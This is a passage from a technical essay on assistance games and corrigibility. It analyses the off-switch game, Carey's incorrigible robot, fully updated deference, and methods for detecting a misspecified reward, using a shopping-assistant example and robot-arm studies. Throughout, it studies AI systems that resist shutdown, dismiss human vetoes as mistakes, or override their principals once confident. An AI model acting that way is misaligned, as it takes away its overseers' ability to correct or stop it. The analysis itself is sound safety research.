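If every hypothesis gives the action a positive value, the probability that *U* is negative is zero, so waiting gains nothing over acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for a robot certain of a single reward, waiting is one of the best options if the person is perfectly rational, and is worse than acting or switching off if she isn't.

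*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error has this effect. A robot chooses between a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the right formula in 90% of cases, but in the other 10% a programmer has got the sign wrong, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values are more than 1, so the faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever θ is. It doesn't know θ at first and treats the person's orders as evidence about it, but that evidence can't change its choice, so it ignores every order to take the safe action.

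The error does harm when the formula is wrong and θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the game's expected value is negative whatever the person does.

In Carey's second game, the person can order a shutdown after the robot has started on the risky path but before the damage occurs. Shutdown is worth 0. The faulty robot expects 2 or 54 from carrying on, so it ignores this order too, and the expected value stays negative. If the designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can always order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. She gets a value of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the other 10%, an average of 0.9.

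The faulty robot may be quite uncertain about θ when it ignores her. That uncertainty doesn't make it defer, because the robot is sure the risky action is good and unsure only how good. Carey points out that the theorems about obedient value learners assume a correct belief about θ, which a robot with the wrong formula can't have.

Leaving out a feature is a less extreme mistake than a sign error, but it can have the same effect. Suppose the loud industrial machine is on sale, so it is both slow and cheap. It then scores +10 under both "wants slow" and "wants cheap", and the assistant is ready to buy it before observing any choices. If Ana vetoes the purchase, her veto is a mistake under both rewards. That mistake is equally probable under each, so the odds between them don't change, even after a hundred vetoes. This failure can therefore occur at even odds, without confidence in either reward.

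### When waiting has a cost

A penalty for waiting works like a penalty for asking a question, so a penalty of 0.1 again makes the assistant stop waiting at odds of 99 to 1. The penalty can be inconvenience rather than money. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post that relaxes the assumptions of the off-switch game one at a time, describes a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. Nobody would put up with this for long, so a useful robot has to take some actions without checking.

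An assistant that skips the wait for this reason will still obey. If Ana sees the order going through and tells it to stop, an assistant that treats her vetoes as reliable will become certain that she "wants cheap" and cancel. Skipping the wait removes only her invitation to object, which matters most when she wouldn't notice the purchase in time.

Shutting down can also be a loss, because a robot that is off can't help with anything else. This doesn't matter in the original game, which has only one round. The post considers a game of a hundred rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot learns that the first action is bad, but the second may still be good, so it stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second action in the next. This is mild disobedience, since the robot doesn't carry out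 the action she rejected. If the person can also reply "wait", the robot becomes obedient again. She can then use "shut off" only when nothing the robot could do would be worthwhile, so the robot has no reason to resist.

### When the assistant thinks the person makes mistakes

A robot has a stronger reason to resist vetoes when it expects some of them to be mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

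They also work out how the robot's uncertainty trades off against the person's errors. Let π(*U*) be the probability that the person lets an action of value *U* go ahead, and let the robot's belief about *U* be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(C)$$

Here π′ is the rate at which approval rises with value, and *C* is the event that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person tends to override bad guesses. The second is what it would expect to lose if overrides came at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ shrinks and the first term approaches zero, but the second doesn't, because the robot still expects the person to make mistakes sometimes. So if the action looks good on balance, a robot that is confident enough will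 always stop deferring to someone who makes mistakes.

Neth gives an example in which a few human mistakes can be enough to make a robot stop deferring. The robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It believes the booking's value is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like the hotel. Booking immediately has an expected value of 40. If Alice never makes a mistake, the robot does slightly better by deferring, because it then books only if she wants the hotel. The probability that she wants it is 0.9, and the booking is worth 45 on average when she does, so deferring has an expected value of 40.5.

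Now suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. She approves a good booking with probability 1 − ε and a bad one, worth −5 on average, with probability ε. Deferring is then worth

$$0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;-\; 0.1\,\varepsilon \times 5 \;=\; 40.5 - 41\,\varepsilon$$

This falls below 40 when ε exceeds about 1.2%. Above that rate, the robot books without letting her decide.

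Neth argues that a robot might expect such errors because it could mishear Alice, or because she could be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically. Designers could try to build a robot that ignores these possibilities, but it would do badly wherever it had to understand people, such as in the negotiation game *Diplomacy*. Even if 1.2% is too pessimistic for a simple yes or no, for any error rate above zero there is a level of confidence at which the robot stops deferring.

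The robot in this example is still willing to listen to Alice. At an error rate of 2%, deferring to her is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and then deciding is worth 40. Hearing her answer is worth no more than booking immediately, because the robot would book whatever she said. Willingness to listen is therefore a much weaker property than willingness to defer.

The off-switch game appealed to people who doubted that designers could write down the right reward function, because a robot that always deferred could be safe without one. Neth's main complaint is that if people make mistakes, whether the robot defers depends on its prior. A good prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard to specify as the right reward function. Overriding a probable mistake is reasonable from the robot's point of view, but someone who can see that its prior is bad would disagree.

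### Four vetoes

Suppose the shopping assistant assumes that Ana gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. It is considering the original industrial machine, worth +10 under "wants slow" and −10 under "wants cheap". Once it is 95% sure of "wants slow", it no longer gains by committing to follow her verdict, just as it would no longer gain by asking a free question. It typically reaches that confidence, which is odds of 19 to 1, after about 16 choices.

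From then on, a single veto no longer changes what it does. It divides the odds by 19, because a veto is 19 times as probable under "wants cheap" as under "wants slow". If the odds were higher than that to begin with, the assistant still thinks that buying is right. After fifty choices, at the average odds, Ana has to veto the machine four times:

| Vetoes so far | Odds for "wants slow" | Assistant's probability that all the vetoes were slips | Value it puts on buying |
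|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,100 to 1 | – | +10.0 |
| 1 | 426 to 1 | 99.8% | +10.0 |
| 2 | 22 to 1 | 95.7% | +9.1 |
| 3 | 1.2 to 1 | 54% | +0.8 |
| 4 | 1 to 16 | 6% | −8.8 |

The third column is also the probability of "wants slow", since a veto is a slip only if Ana wants slow machines. She can hear that the machine is loud, so none of her vetoes is a slip, but each time the assistant decides that she probably pressed the wrong button.

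The number of vetoes she needs varies with her shopping history. At one standard deviation either side of the average log odds, she would need two or five. The number also grows by about one for every 16 further choices, so an assistant that has served her for years is harder to stop than a new one. After 1,000 choices, the average is 62 vetoes.

Four is also an optimistic count, because it is right only if Ana's mistakes are independent. If the assistant suspects a lasting misunderstanding, for example that she has confused this machine with another model, it will expect her to repeat the same mistake. Further vetoes then give it little new information, and it may never stop. If it can complete the purchase after the first veto, she doesn't get to make the other three.

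How long an assistant keeps deferring depends as much on the kind of error it assumes as on the error rate. Under the Boltzmann formula, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 1, an assistant that thinks 10 units are at stake expects a mistaken verdict about once in 22,000 times. It therefore keeps deferring until the odds pass 22,000 to 1, which takes about 56 choices, more than three times as many as with a fixed error rate of 5%. The fixed rate is more realistic for errors unrelated to the stakes, such as a misheard word.

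Designers could preserve deference by making the assistant less sure than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian update. Aiming for that match is sensible if the model is right, but here an exact update gives odds of 8,100 to 1 in favor of a wrong reward.

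### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn more only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is known for an objection based on this possibility. The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains technical subjects.

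The article begins with the case for optimism. An AI thinks that one of three utility functions, *U*₁, *U*₂ and *U*₃, is the right one, and gives each a probability of one third. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI also believes that people know which one is right and will pursue it fairly well if left to themselves. It starts to optimize mainly for *U*₁, and sees its programmers walking toward the shutdown button. It concludes that *U*₁ is wrong and now gives *U*₂ and *U*₃ 50% each. It can optimize the average of those two, or shut down and leave the matter to people. It prefers to shut down if

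$$\tfrac12 U_2(u) + \tfrac12 U_3(u) \;<\; \tfrac12 U_2(v_2) + \tfrac12 U_3(v_3)$$

where *u* is the outcome of optimizing the average, and *v*₂ and *v*₃ are the outcomes that people would bring about if *U*₂ or *U*₃ were right.

For example, suppose the AI doesn't know which of two reward functions is right. If it knew, it could score 100 by the right one, but only by scoring 0 by the other. Its best compromise scores 55 by both, while people would score 60 by whichever is right. The AI is a better optimizer than people, but it shuts down because their 60 is higher than its 55.

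The AI may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which function is right, and then optimize that one. If it expects to identify the right function with probability *q*, the expected value of doing this is 100*q*, which exceeds the 60 from shutdown when *q* is above 60%. An AI that is good at learning will then resist shutdown because it is uncertain but expects to learn the answer soon. People might do better than 60 after a shutdown, since they could repair the AI and restart it. If that raised their result to 95, the AI would need to be more than 95% sure of learning the right function before it resisted, but a good enough learner would still resist.

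Arbital argues that making the AI believe it can't find out which function is right wouldn't fix this, because it would undermine the AI's reason for deferring. The AI defers because it thinks people act differently depending on which function is right, so it can learn by watching them. If people would act the same either way, and their behaviour would score fairly well on both functions, the AI can probably find something that scores better on both. If its uncertainty has nothing to do with people's behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them and will optimize the average of the functions. The post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* makes a similar point about caution in general. A Bayesian agent that expects no further evidence about its utility function acts as if the average were its known goal, however uncertain it is.

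Arbital then considers the utility function *T* that the AI would arrive at after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably collect. If *T* is far from *V*, what people really want, the fully updated AI has the same reasons to resist correction as an AI programmed with *T* from the start. An AI that can foresee where the evidence will lead already has those reasons. It also has a reason to stop its designers from changing the prior or the rule for updating it, because a different prior would lead to something other than *T*.

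The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has something to learn from people. But if every reward it considers is about paperclips, it can't learn that people don't want paperclips.

### If the true reward were on the list

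Defenders of assistance games reply that this objection treats two separate problems as one. In Arbital's example, the AI gives *V* no probability, so it ends up with the wrong goal however much it learns. If *V* were among the three functions and the AI interpreted behaviour correctly, it would refuse to shut down only when it judged that staying on would serve *V* better, and on average it would be right. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts this consequence and calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible", meaning that it does what people want but doesn't let them correct it.

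A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* similarly says that a person's irrationality does little damage unless the robot has a wrong model of how she errs or a prior that leaves out her values.

Ana's case supports these replies within their limits. If her true reward were one of the assistant's two hypotheses and its model of her choices were correct, it would be wrong only about once in every 8,100 times it reached odds of 8,100 to 1. Nearly all her vetoes of machines it favoured at those odds would be slips, and she would be better off on average if it overrode them. An assistant can therefore stop deferring even when the true reward is among its hypotheses, because of ordinary losses from waiting, an ordinary rate of human error, or the prospect of learning more later.

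The missing reward makes the result harmful because the assistant can reach the same odds while being wrong every time, so the vetoes it dismisses are correct. Misreading the person can have the same effect even when the true reward is on the list. But one of the failures always involves a missing reward, because if an action is bad for Ana and every reward on the list counts it as good, the true reward can't be on the list.

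We can't expect a more capable AI to correct the mistake by itself, because it has made no error by the standard its designers gave it. Greater intelligence helps it predict what people will do and find better plans, but it can't raise the probability of a true reward whose prior is zero.

The replies also assume that the assistant's prior is right, which is when an off switch is least needed. Carey argues that the purpose of a shutdown button is to work when every other safeguard has failed, including the designers' choice of hypotheses. On that view, we can't defend an assistant by saying that it would accept correction, or wouldn't need any, if its prior were right. There is still some reason to be hopeful about assistance games, since full updating may be a long way off, and in the meantime an uncertain assistant may defer often enough for people to improve its model of them. But that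 depends on how fast the assistant becomes confident, and Ana's assistant became confident after only 16 choices.

Arbital suggests that the AI should share its designers' doubts. The designers want to shut it down because they expect it to reach the wrong conclusion even after considering all the evidence, including the fact that they want to shut it down. An ordinary Bayesian can't easily believe this about itself, because it would update on that evidence and then trust the result. Arbital compares the problem to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a reliable predictor has told you that whichever of two cities you choose will be the wrong one. Some decision theories can represent the puzzle, but the article leaves open whether any can produce an assistant that doubts its own list of rewards. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids the need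 for such doubt by ranking deference above the task reward, and claims the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game.

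## Noticing that no available reward fits

Ana's assistant treats her first few vetoes as slips and never considers whether both of its rewards are wrong. Bayes' rule gives it no way to do so, because the posterior indicates only which of the available values are "less bad" than the others, as Kruschke (2013) observes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the total probability of Ana's choices, but that number shrinks with every choice even under a perfect model. To find out whether its best reward is any good, the assistant needs to compare it with something outside its list.

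### Comparing every reward with chance

Random choice is one possible standard. Designers usually fix β, the parameter for how reliably the person picks the better option. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let a robot infer β together with the reward:

$$b'(\theta,\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid \theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)}{\sum_{\theta',\beta'} P(u \mid \theta',\beta')\,b(\theta',\beta')}$$

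Here *u* is what the person did, θ is a set of reward weights, and *b* and *b′* are the robot's beliefs before and after it sees *u*. At β = 0 every reward makes the same prediction, that the person acts at random. A reward that explains her actions well fits best at a high β, and a reward that explains them badly fits best near zero. Bobu and colleagues call the inferred β the robot's situational confidence. The robot raises a flag if the most probable β is below a threshold ε under every reward:

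$$\arg\max_{\beta}\, b'(\beta \mid \theta) < \epsilon \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

All the weight vectors must have the same length, since doubling the weights and halving β changes no prediction. The method also helps without a flag. If β is near zero for every reward, the rewards all give nearly the same predictions, so an action the robot can't explain hardly changes its belief about what the person wants.

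Suppose Ana's assistant infers β in this way. In the original shop she takes the slower appliance 68% of the time, which "wants slow" fits best at β = 0.75. She takes the cheaper one half of the time, so "wants cheap" fits best at β = 0. The assistant still becomes confident in "wants slow", but more slowly, because "wants cheap" can now treat her choices as random instead of predicting them wrongly. The odds for "wants slow" take roughly 70 choices to reach 99 to 1, compared with 26 when β was fixed at 1. With a threshold of 0.5, chance raises the flag in about 28% of histories after 26 choices but in fewer than 2% after 300, so more evidence makes the assistant less likely to notice that anything is wrong.

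The method does much better in the shop where slow appliances are mostly loud. Ana takes the slower appliance only 41% of the time and the cheaper one 50% of the time, so both rewards fit best at β = 0. An assistant with β fixed at 1 became sure that she wanted cheap appliances. With an assistant that infers β, the flag is up in about 90% of histories after 26 choices. Situational confidence therefore catches a wrong reward that is favored only because the alternatives fit worse, but not one that is a fairly good proxy.

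### Twelve people and a cup of coffee

Bobu and colleagues tested the method with 12 people, who each guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot used three features: the efficiency of the motion, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from the laptop. It initially assigned equal probability to 19 combinations of weights on these features and to nine values of β between 0.01 and 100.

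When the participants' task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations, each used alone, led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 together, the robot still found the right weights, but the most probable β was about 1, down from 100 for a single good demonstration. When the task was to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, it spread its belief evenly over the weights and favoured the lowest values of β, so it would have correctly flagged that no available reward fit.

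Two other cases went less well. In one, people again had to keep the cup away from their bodies, but the arm started from a different position, and some of their paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such path, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop, and the robot's available rewards explained those demonstrations poorly. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, although the laptop was still the most likely explanation by a small margin.

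The last case produced the opposite error. The robot had the relevant feature, the distance to the table, but its formula added up this distance over the whole path. The best path by that formula lowers the cup immediately and then moves it along just above the table. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot treated their demonstrations as careless. One demonstration wasn't enough for it to identify the right weights, but all 12 together were.

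More demonstrations helped in both of these cases, but in the first they helped only because some people's paths distinguished avoiding the body from avoiding the laptop. If everyone had started where avoiding one meant avoiding the other, further demonstrations would have strengthened the mistake. Ana's original shop has the same problem, because the slower appliance is the quieter one in 70% of pairs however long she shops there.

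### Wasted effort as a sign of misunderstanding

People more often correct a robot than give it a full demonstration, and the robot must then respond while it is moving. Joint inference over the weights and β is too slow for that, so in their 2018 paper Bobu and colleagues derived a shortcut. Suppose someone pushes the arm with joint torques *u*, and the push changes the recorded features of its path. The robot works out *u\**, the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount. The log-likelihood of β, leaving out a constant, is then

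$$-\beta\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2) + \tfrac{k}{2}\log\beta$$

where *k* is the number of dimensions of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives the estimate:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

The bracket measures wasted effort. If the person wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, she wastes little effort and the estimate is high. If she pushes the arm sideways, away from herself, and it also sinks a little, a robot that records only height registers a large force and a small drop, so the estimate is low. With seven joints, a wasted effort of 0.1 gives an estimate of 35, and a wasted effort of 10 gives 0.35. The later paper also divides by a weight for how much the person minds exerting herself.

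The robot then has to decide which estimates count as low. The researchers told people what to correct, so they knew the purpose of each push they collected. They fitted one distribution to the estimates from pushes the robot could explain and another to the estimates from pushes it couldn't. The robot uses these distributions to calculate the probability that a new push concerns something it records. The ordinary learning rule shifts the weights in proportion to the change in features. The new rule multiplies that shift by a factor between zero and one, which is smaller for pushes that are harder to explain.

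The researchers had 12 people each push the arm once per run, while it carried a cup along a preset path, to correct the cup's height above the table, its distance from them, or its tilt. The robot did not learn during these runs. Afterwards the researchers calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had recorded various subsets of the features, so the same push could be a relevant correction under one subset and an irrelevant one under another.

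Relevant corrections gave significantly higher estimates (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), while estimates for irrelevant ones were close to zero. But the test compares averages, and a robot has to judge one push at a time, so the result doesn't show how often the robot will misjudge a push. The reported figures imply that relevance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates. This may understate how well the method separates the two groups, because a formula that divides by a small number can produce a few enormous values that account for most of the variation.

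The same recordings showed why the robot needs a test like this. Irrelevant pushes also changed the recorded features noticeably, and a robot with a fixed β learns from every change. In one example, a person kept tilting the cup upright while the robot recorded only its height. The robot with a fixed β kept revising its estimate of how much she cared about height, and its path wobbled up and down. The robot that estimated β mostly left its estimate of her preference unchanged.

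A further 12 people compared the two robots directly. They corrected an arm that either carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot recorded the relevant feature in one task but not in another. The researchers showed the participants the right path beforehand, so everyone was teaching the same thing. When the feature was missing, the robot that estimated β ended with significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), measured as the difference in features between its path and the right one. Its weights also changed less along the way. When the robot recorded the feature, the two methods didn't differ significantly, although a study of 12 people could easily miss a small difference.

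The participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which makes sense because the method kept the robot from learning something false but didn't give it a way to represent what they were teaching.

The method also depends on the examples the designers used to calibrate it. They could label a push as irrelevant because they knew which feature they had removed. Nobody can collect pushes about a feature nobody has thought of, so the robot has to treat such pushes like the irrelevant ones in its calibration examples. Another setting describes how much the recorded features scatter when a push is unrelated to them. Bobu and colleagues show that if this setting is far too high or far too low, the robot goes back to learning from every push.

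### Orders that no weights can explain

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a test that doesn't require the robot to estimate β. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features. The robot uses the weights that make the person's orders most probable, with no prior.

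After a single order, this robot obeys if any weights make the ordered action the best one. As such weights are multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the predicted probability of the order approaches one. The most probable weights must predict the order at least as well, so they also rank the ordered action first. The robot would refuse a first order only if no weights make the ordered action the best, as with the middle of three actions whose features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any weights that rank the middle action above one of the others rank the remaining one higher still.

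If such orders are rare, a robot with the right features should agree with nearly every order that it considers on its own. The test is to obey the first *B* orders whatever they are, and to record how often the robot would have obeyed each one if it had been the first:

$$\tilde{O}_1 = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\arg\max_a\, \hat\theta_1(h_i)^{\top}\phi_i(a) = o_i\Big\}$$

Here *oᵢ* is the *i*th order, φᵢ(*a*) gives the features of action *a* in that round, and θ̂₁(*hᵢ*) is the robot's estimate of the weights from that order alone. If the share falls below 1 − ε, the robot concludes that it is probably missing features and keeps obeying. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants.

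In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues ran this test on the first ten orders. A robot that lacked features sometimes earned less reward without the test than one that simply obeyed. Adding the test improved the robot's performance when features were missing and made no difference when none were. The test still works if β is wrong, since a different β rescales the estimated weights without changing which action scores highest. It doesn't apply to a Bayesian robot, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. Milli and colleagues leave open whether a similarly simple property exists for that case.

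This test is less able to detect missing features when the robot records many features relative to the number of actions it can choose from. If a robot records only one feature, just two of ten actions can be best, the one with the most of that feature and the one with the least, so the test soon detects that features are missing. But if it records nine features, each of the ten actions is almost always best under some weights. In the simulated game, a robot that lacked exactly one of the ten features could therefore explain every order. Ana's choices are a more extreme case because she chooses between two appliances at a time. If the weights can be positive or negative, any recorded difference between the two appliances can explain either choice, so the test never detects a missing feature.

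### Simulating the person

Statisticians have a more general method, the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws a hypothesis from the posterior, uses it to simulate a data set as large as the real one, and calculates a summary statistic. After repeating this many times, the analyst checks whether the same statistic for the real data is unusual among the simulated values. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulations at least as extreme as the real data.

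Ana's assistant can run this check on how often she takes the slower appliance. After 50 choices it almost always draws "wants slow", so at β = 1 its simulated Anas take the slower appliance 73% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points across simulations. The real Ana's typical share of 68% is less than one standard deviation below that average, and about one simulation in four gives a share that low or lower. The check therefore reveals no problem, even though the assistant by now puts odds of 8,100 to 1 on a wrong reward.

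The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, so the five-point gap reaches two standard deviations after about 300 choices. The assistant stopped asking questions after about 26, and by 300 its typical odds are around 10<sup>23</sup> to 1. Even at 300 choices, the check misses the gap in about half of all histories, because Ana's actual share varies around 68%. The assistant needs about 850 choices for a 90% chance of noticing the gap.

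The delay depends on two different divergences. Confidence grows with the lead of the closest reward over its rival, 0.18 nats per choice in the original shop. Evidence of misfit grows with the closest reward's own divergence from Ana's behaviour, which is only 0.006. Questions end when the first total reaches about 4.6 nats, while a gap of two standard deviations corresponds to about 2 nats of the second. The order in which the two happen can change from shop to shop:

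| Share of pairs where the slower appliance is quieter | Reward the assistant settles on | Choices until it stops asking | Choices until the gap reaches two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | "wants slow" | 13 | 47 |
| 70% | "wants slow" | 26 | 300 |
| 40% | "wants cheap" | 51 | 15 |

The check works in time only in the last shop, where the favoured reward fits badly and has a small lead. In the other two shops, the assistant stops asking before the check can detect the poor fit. The gap in the top row has the opposite sign because Ana takes the slower appliance more reliably than the assistant expects. An assistant that watched only for unexpected mistakes would miss this gap.

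If the assistant infers β, this check becomes useless, because the assistant's prediction moves to 68% along with the data and the p-value stays near one half however long she shops. Gelman (2016) notes that some Bayesians dislike posterior predictive checks because they use the data twice, once to fit the model and once to test it, and so have little power. He answers that low power means the check tests an aspect of the data that the model fits almost automatically. To test its model, the assistant has to check a different aspect.

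One option is to compare choices made in different circumstances. Suppose Ana buys some appliances in the original shop and others in the shop where slow ones are mostly loud. She takes the slower one 68% of the time in the first and 41% in the second, and no single β can make "wants slow" predict both. About 25 choices in each shop are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors, so fifty choices from two shops are more informative than 300 from one. Bobu and colleagues similarly say that demonstrations must be diverse as well as numerous, especially when the robot has so many hypotheses that one of them can explain almost any single observation.

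### Who does the checking

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that checks like these are not part of Bayesian updating. They give an example from their own work on American elections, where they first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the fitted curves against the survey data showed that this was wrong, so they let the effect vary by state, and learned that rich and poor voters differ far more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the larger model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

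They compare the statistician and the model to a principal and an agent in economics, such as an employer and a worker whose interests may differ. The Bayesian agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly right and can learn only by updating. The statistician, as principal, knows that the model is false and looks for where it fails. Ana's assistant is such an agent without a principal, unless its designers watch it or make it do some of this checking itself.

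Kruschke agrees that checking the model is essential but disputes that the check has to be non-Bayesian. In his view, a scientist who sees a pattern in a graph may be doing something like Bayesian inference over a vast mental library of patterns. He also distrusts the p-value, because it depends on which summary the analyst picks. In his example, 50 data points follow a visible curve and the model is a straight line. A summary based on the two end points and the two middle ones gives a p-value of 0.116, too high to reject the line. When he adds a curvature term to the model, the term's 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.26, well away from zero. He therefore recommends expanding the model directly and using Bayesian estimation to judge whether the new term matters.

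That is good advice for an analyst who can see the curve, but it is harder for an assistant to follow, because somebody has to propose noise before the assistant can estimate a weight for it. With a p-value, an analyst can at least reject a model without having an alternative, which is why Gelman and Shalizi use one.

An unattended assistant also needs to know how often its alarm will be false, and statisticians disagree about whether posterior predictive p-values should provide that rate. Even when the model is right, a p-value below 0.05 need not occur 5% of the time. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, regards this as a feature because he uses the checks to explore how a model fails, not to reject it at a set rate. Greenland, an epidemiologist, objects to it. His concern seems more pressing for an assistant that must decide by itself when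 to interrupt someone. Repeated checking adds to the problem, because an assistant that tests for a gap of two standard deviations after every choice will eventually raise a false alarm even with a perfect model.

### An alarm with several possible causes

Even when a check correctly detects that something in the model is wrong, the error may not be in the reward. The gap that Ana's assistant finds after 300 choices would be the same if she actually wanted slow appliances and were a little less careful than the assistant assumed. Gelman and Shalizi point out that every model used in social science is false and that a moderate amount of data is often enough to reject it. A sensitive check will therefore eventually detect a harmless error.

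The Boltzmann formula itself can make it look as though no available reward fits. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another 37 people saw the same left path and three nearly identical paths on the right. The formula treats these as three separate options, so it predicts that the share going left will fall to 23%, but 41% went left. The gap was wide enough to be significant with only 37 choices (p < 0.05). An alternative formula that counts similar paths as partly the same option predicted 47.5%, which the data did not contradict.

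No reward was missing in this comparison, because the researchers had inferred how much people liked left and right from the first group's choices. But a robot using only the standard formula would have explained the second group's choices poorly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that situational confidence has this limitation too, since a low β can result from either a bad list of rewards or a bad model of how people choose. If the choice formula is at fault and a designer responds to an alarm by adding new rewards, the assistant may use one of them to explain the formula's errors. Its estimate of what the person wants would then get worse even though it fits their choices better.

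## Wrong rewards that fit everything the assistant can see

If a poor model of how the person chooses is causing alarms, the designer can let the assistant learn that model along with the reward. But the assistant could then blame its own errors on the person's judgement.

### Blaming the person

In the original shop, an assistant that infers β settles on about 0.75 under "wants slow", which matches the 68% of pairs in which Ana picks the slower appliance. The assistant concludes that she wants slow appliances but mistakenly picks the faster one in about a third of pairs. She actually wants quiet appliances and makes a mistake in 5% of pairs.

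No test on the assistant's records can distinguish this account from the real process. Once the assistant knows which appliance is slower, nothing else it records is informative about noise, so Ana's chance of taking the slower one is 68% at any price, on any day and after any earlier purchases. The fitted hypothesis therefore gives every possible sequence of choices the same probability as the real process does. A test that rejects "wants slow" 5% of the time when it is true will also reject it 5% of the time here, however many choices Ana has made.

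The assistant still becomes confident, but it takes more choices. "Wants slow" gains 0.066 nats per choice on "wants cheap", instead of 0.18 with β fixed at 1. After fifty choices, the typical odds are about 27 to 1 instead of 8,100 to 1. After 200 choices, they are more than half a million to 1.

This delay doesn't make Ana any better at stopping the assistant. If the assistant applies the same 32% error rate to her vetoes, each veto divides the odds by about 2.1, compared with 19 at the 5% error rate. After fifty choices she needs five vetoes to stop the industrial washing machine, one more than before, even though the odds she has to overcome are 300 times lower.

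### Situations that would expose the error

Statisticians call two explanations observationally equivalent if no available data could separate them. A wrong reward *r* with a fitted β is equivalent to the truth if

$$q_{r,\beta}(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \mu(x) > 0$$

where *x* is a situation as the assistant records it and *μ(x)* is again how often Ana met it. The condition makes the divergence zero but, as with the laundry room, puts no limit on the loss.

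Saving electricity and keeping the bill down were also equivalent, but the assistant stayed undecided between them. Quiet isn't on its list, so its belief doesn't reflect the ambiguity involving quiet.

A change of situation can end the equivalence, since no single β fits both this shop and the one where slow appliances are mostly loud. But a designer may reasonably think that people choose more carefully in some shops than in others, and let β vary between shops. In a shop where the slower appliance is quieter in 55% of pairs, Ana takes it 54.5% of the time. The assistant fits a β of 0.18 and concludes that she is careless there. When β can vary this way, only a shop where slow appliances are usually louder can expose the mistake. Ana would take the slower appliance less than half the time there, and fitting that would require a β below zero, which the model does not allow.

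A richer list of rewards can hide the error too. Bobu and colleagues consider this perhaps the biggest limitation of inferring β: the robot may explain the person's behaviour fairly well with a wrong reward and treat the remaining mismatch as slight randomness. Suppose the shopping assistant also records weight and age, and some weighted sum of its measurements favours the quieter appliance in 90% of pairs. Ana takes the favoured appliance 86% of the time, so the fitted β rises to 1.8, and the assistant reaches odds of 99 to 1 over random choice after about 16 choices. Its situational confidence has risen even though it still doesn't measure noise. It would serve her better in this shop, but the weighted sum may not predict the noise of an industrial machine.

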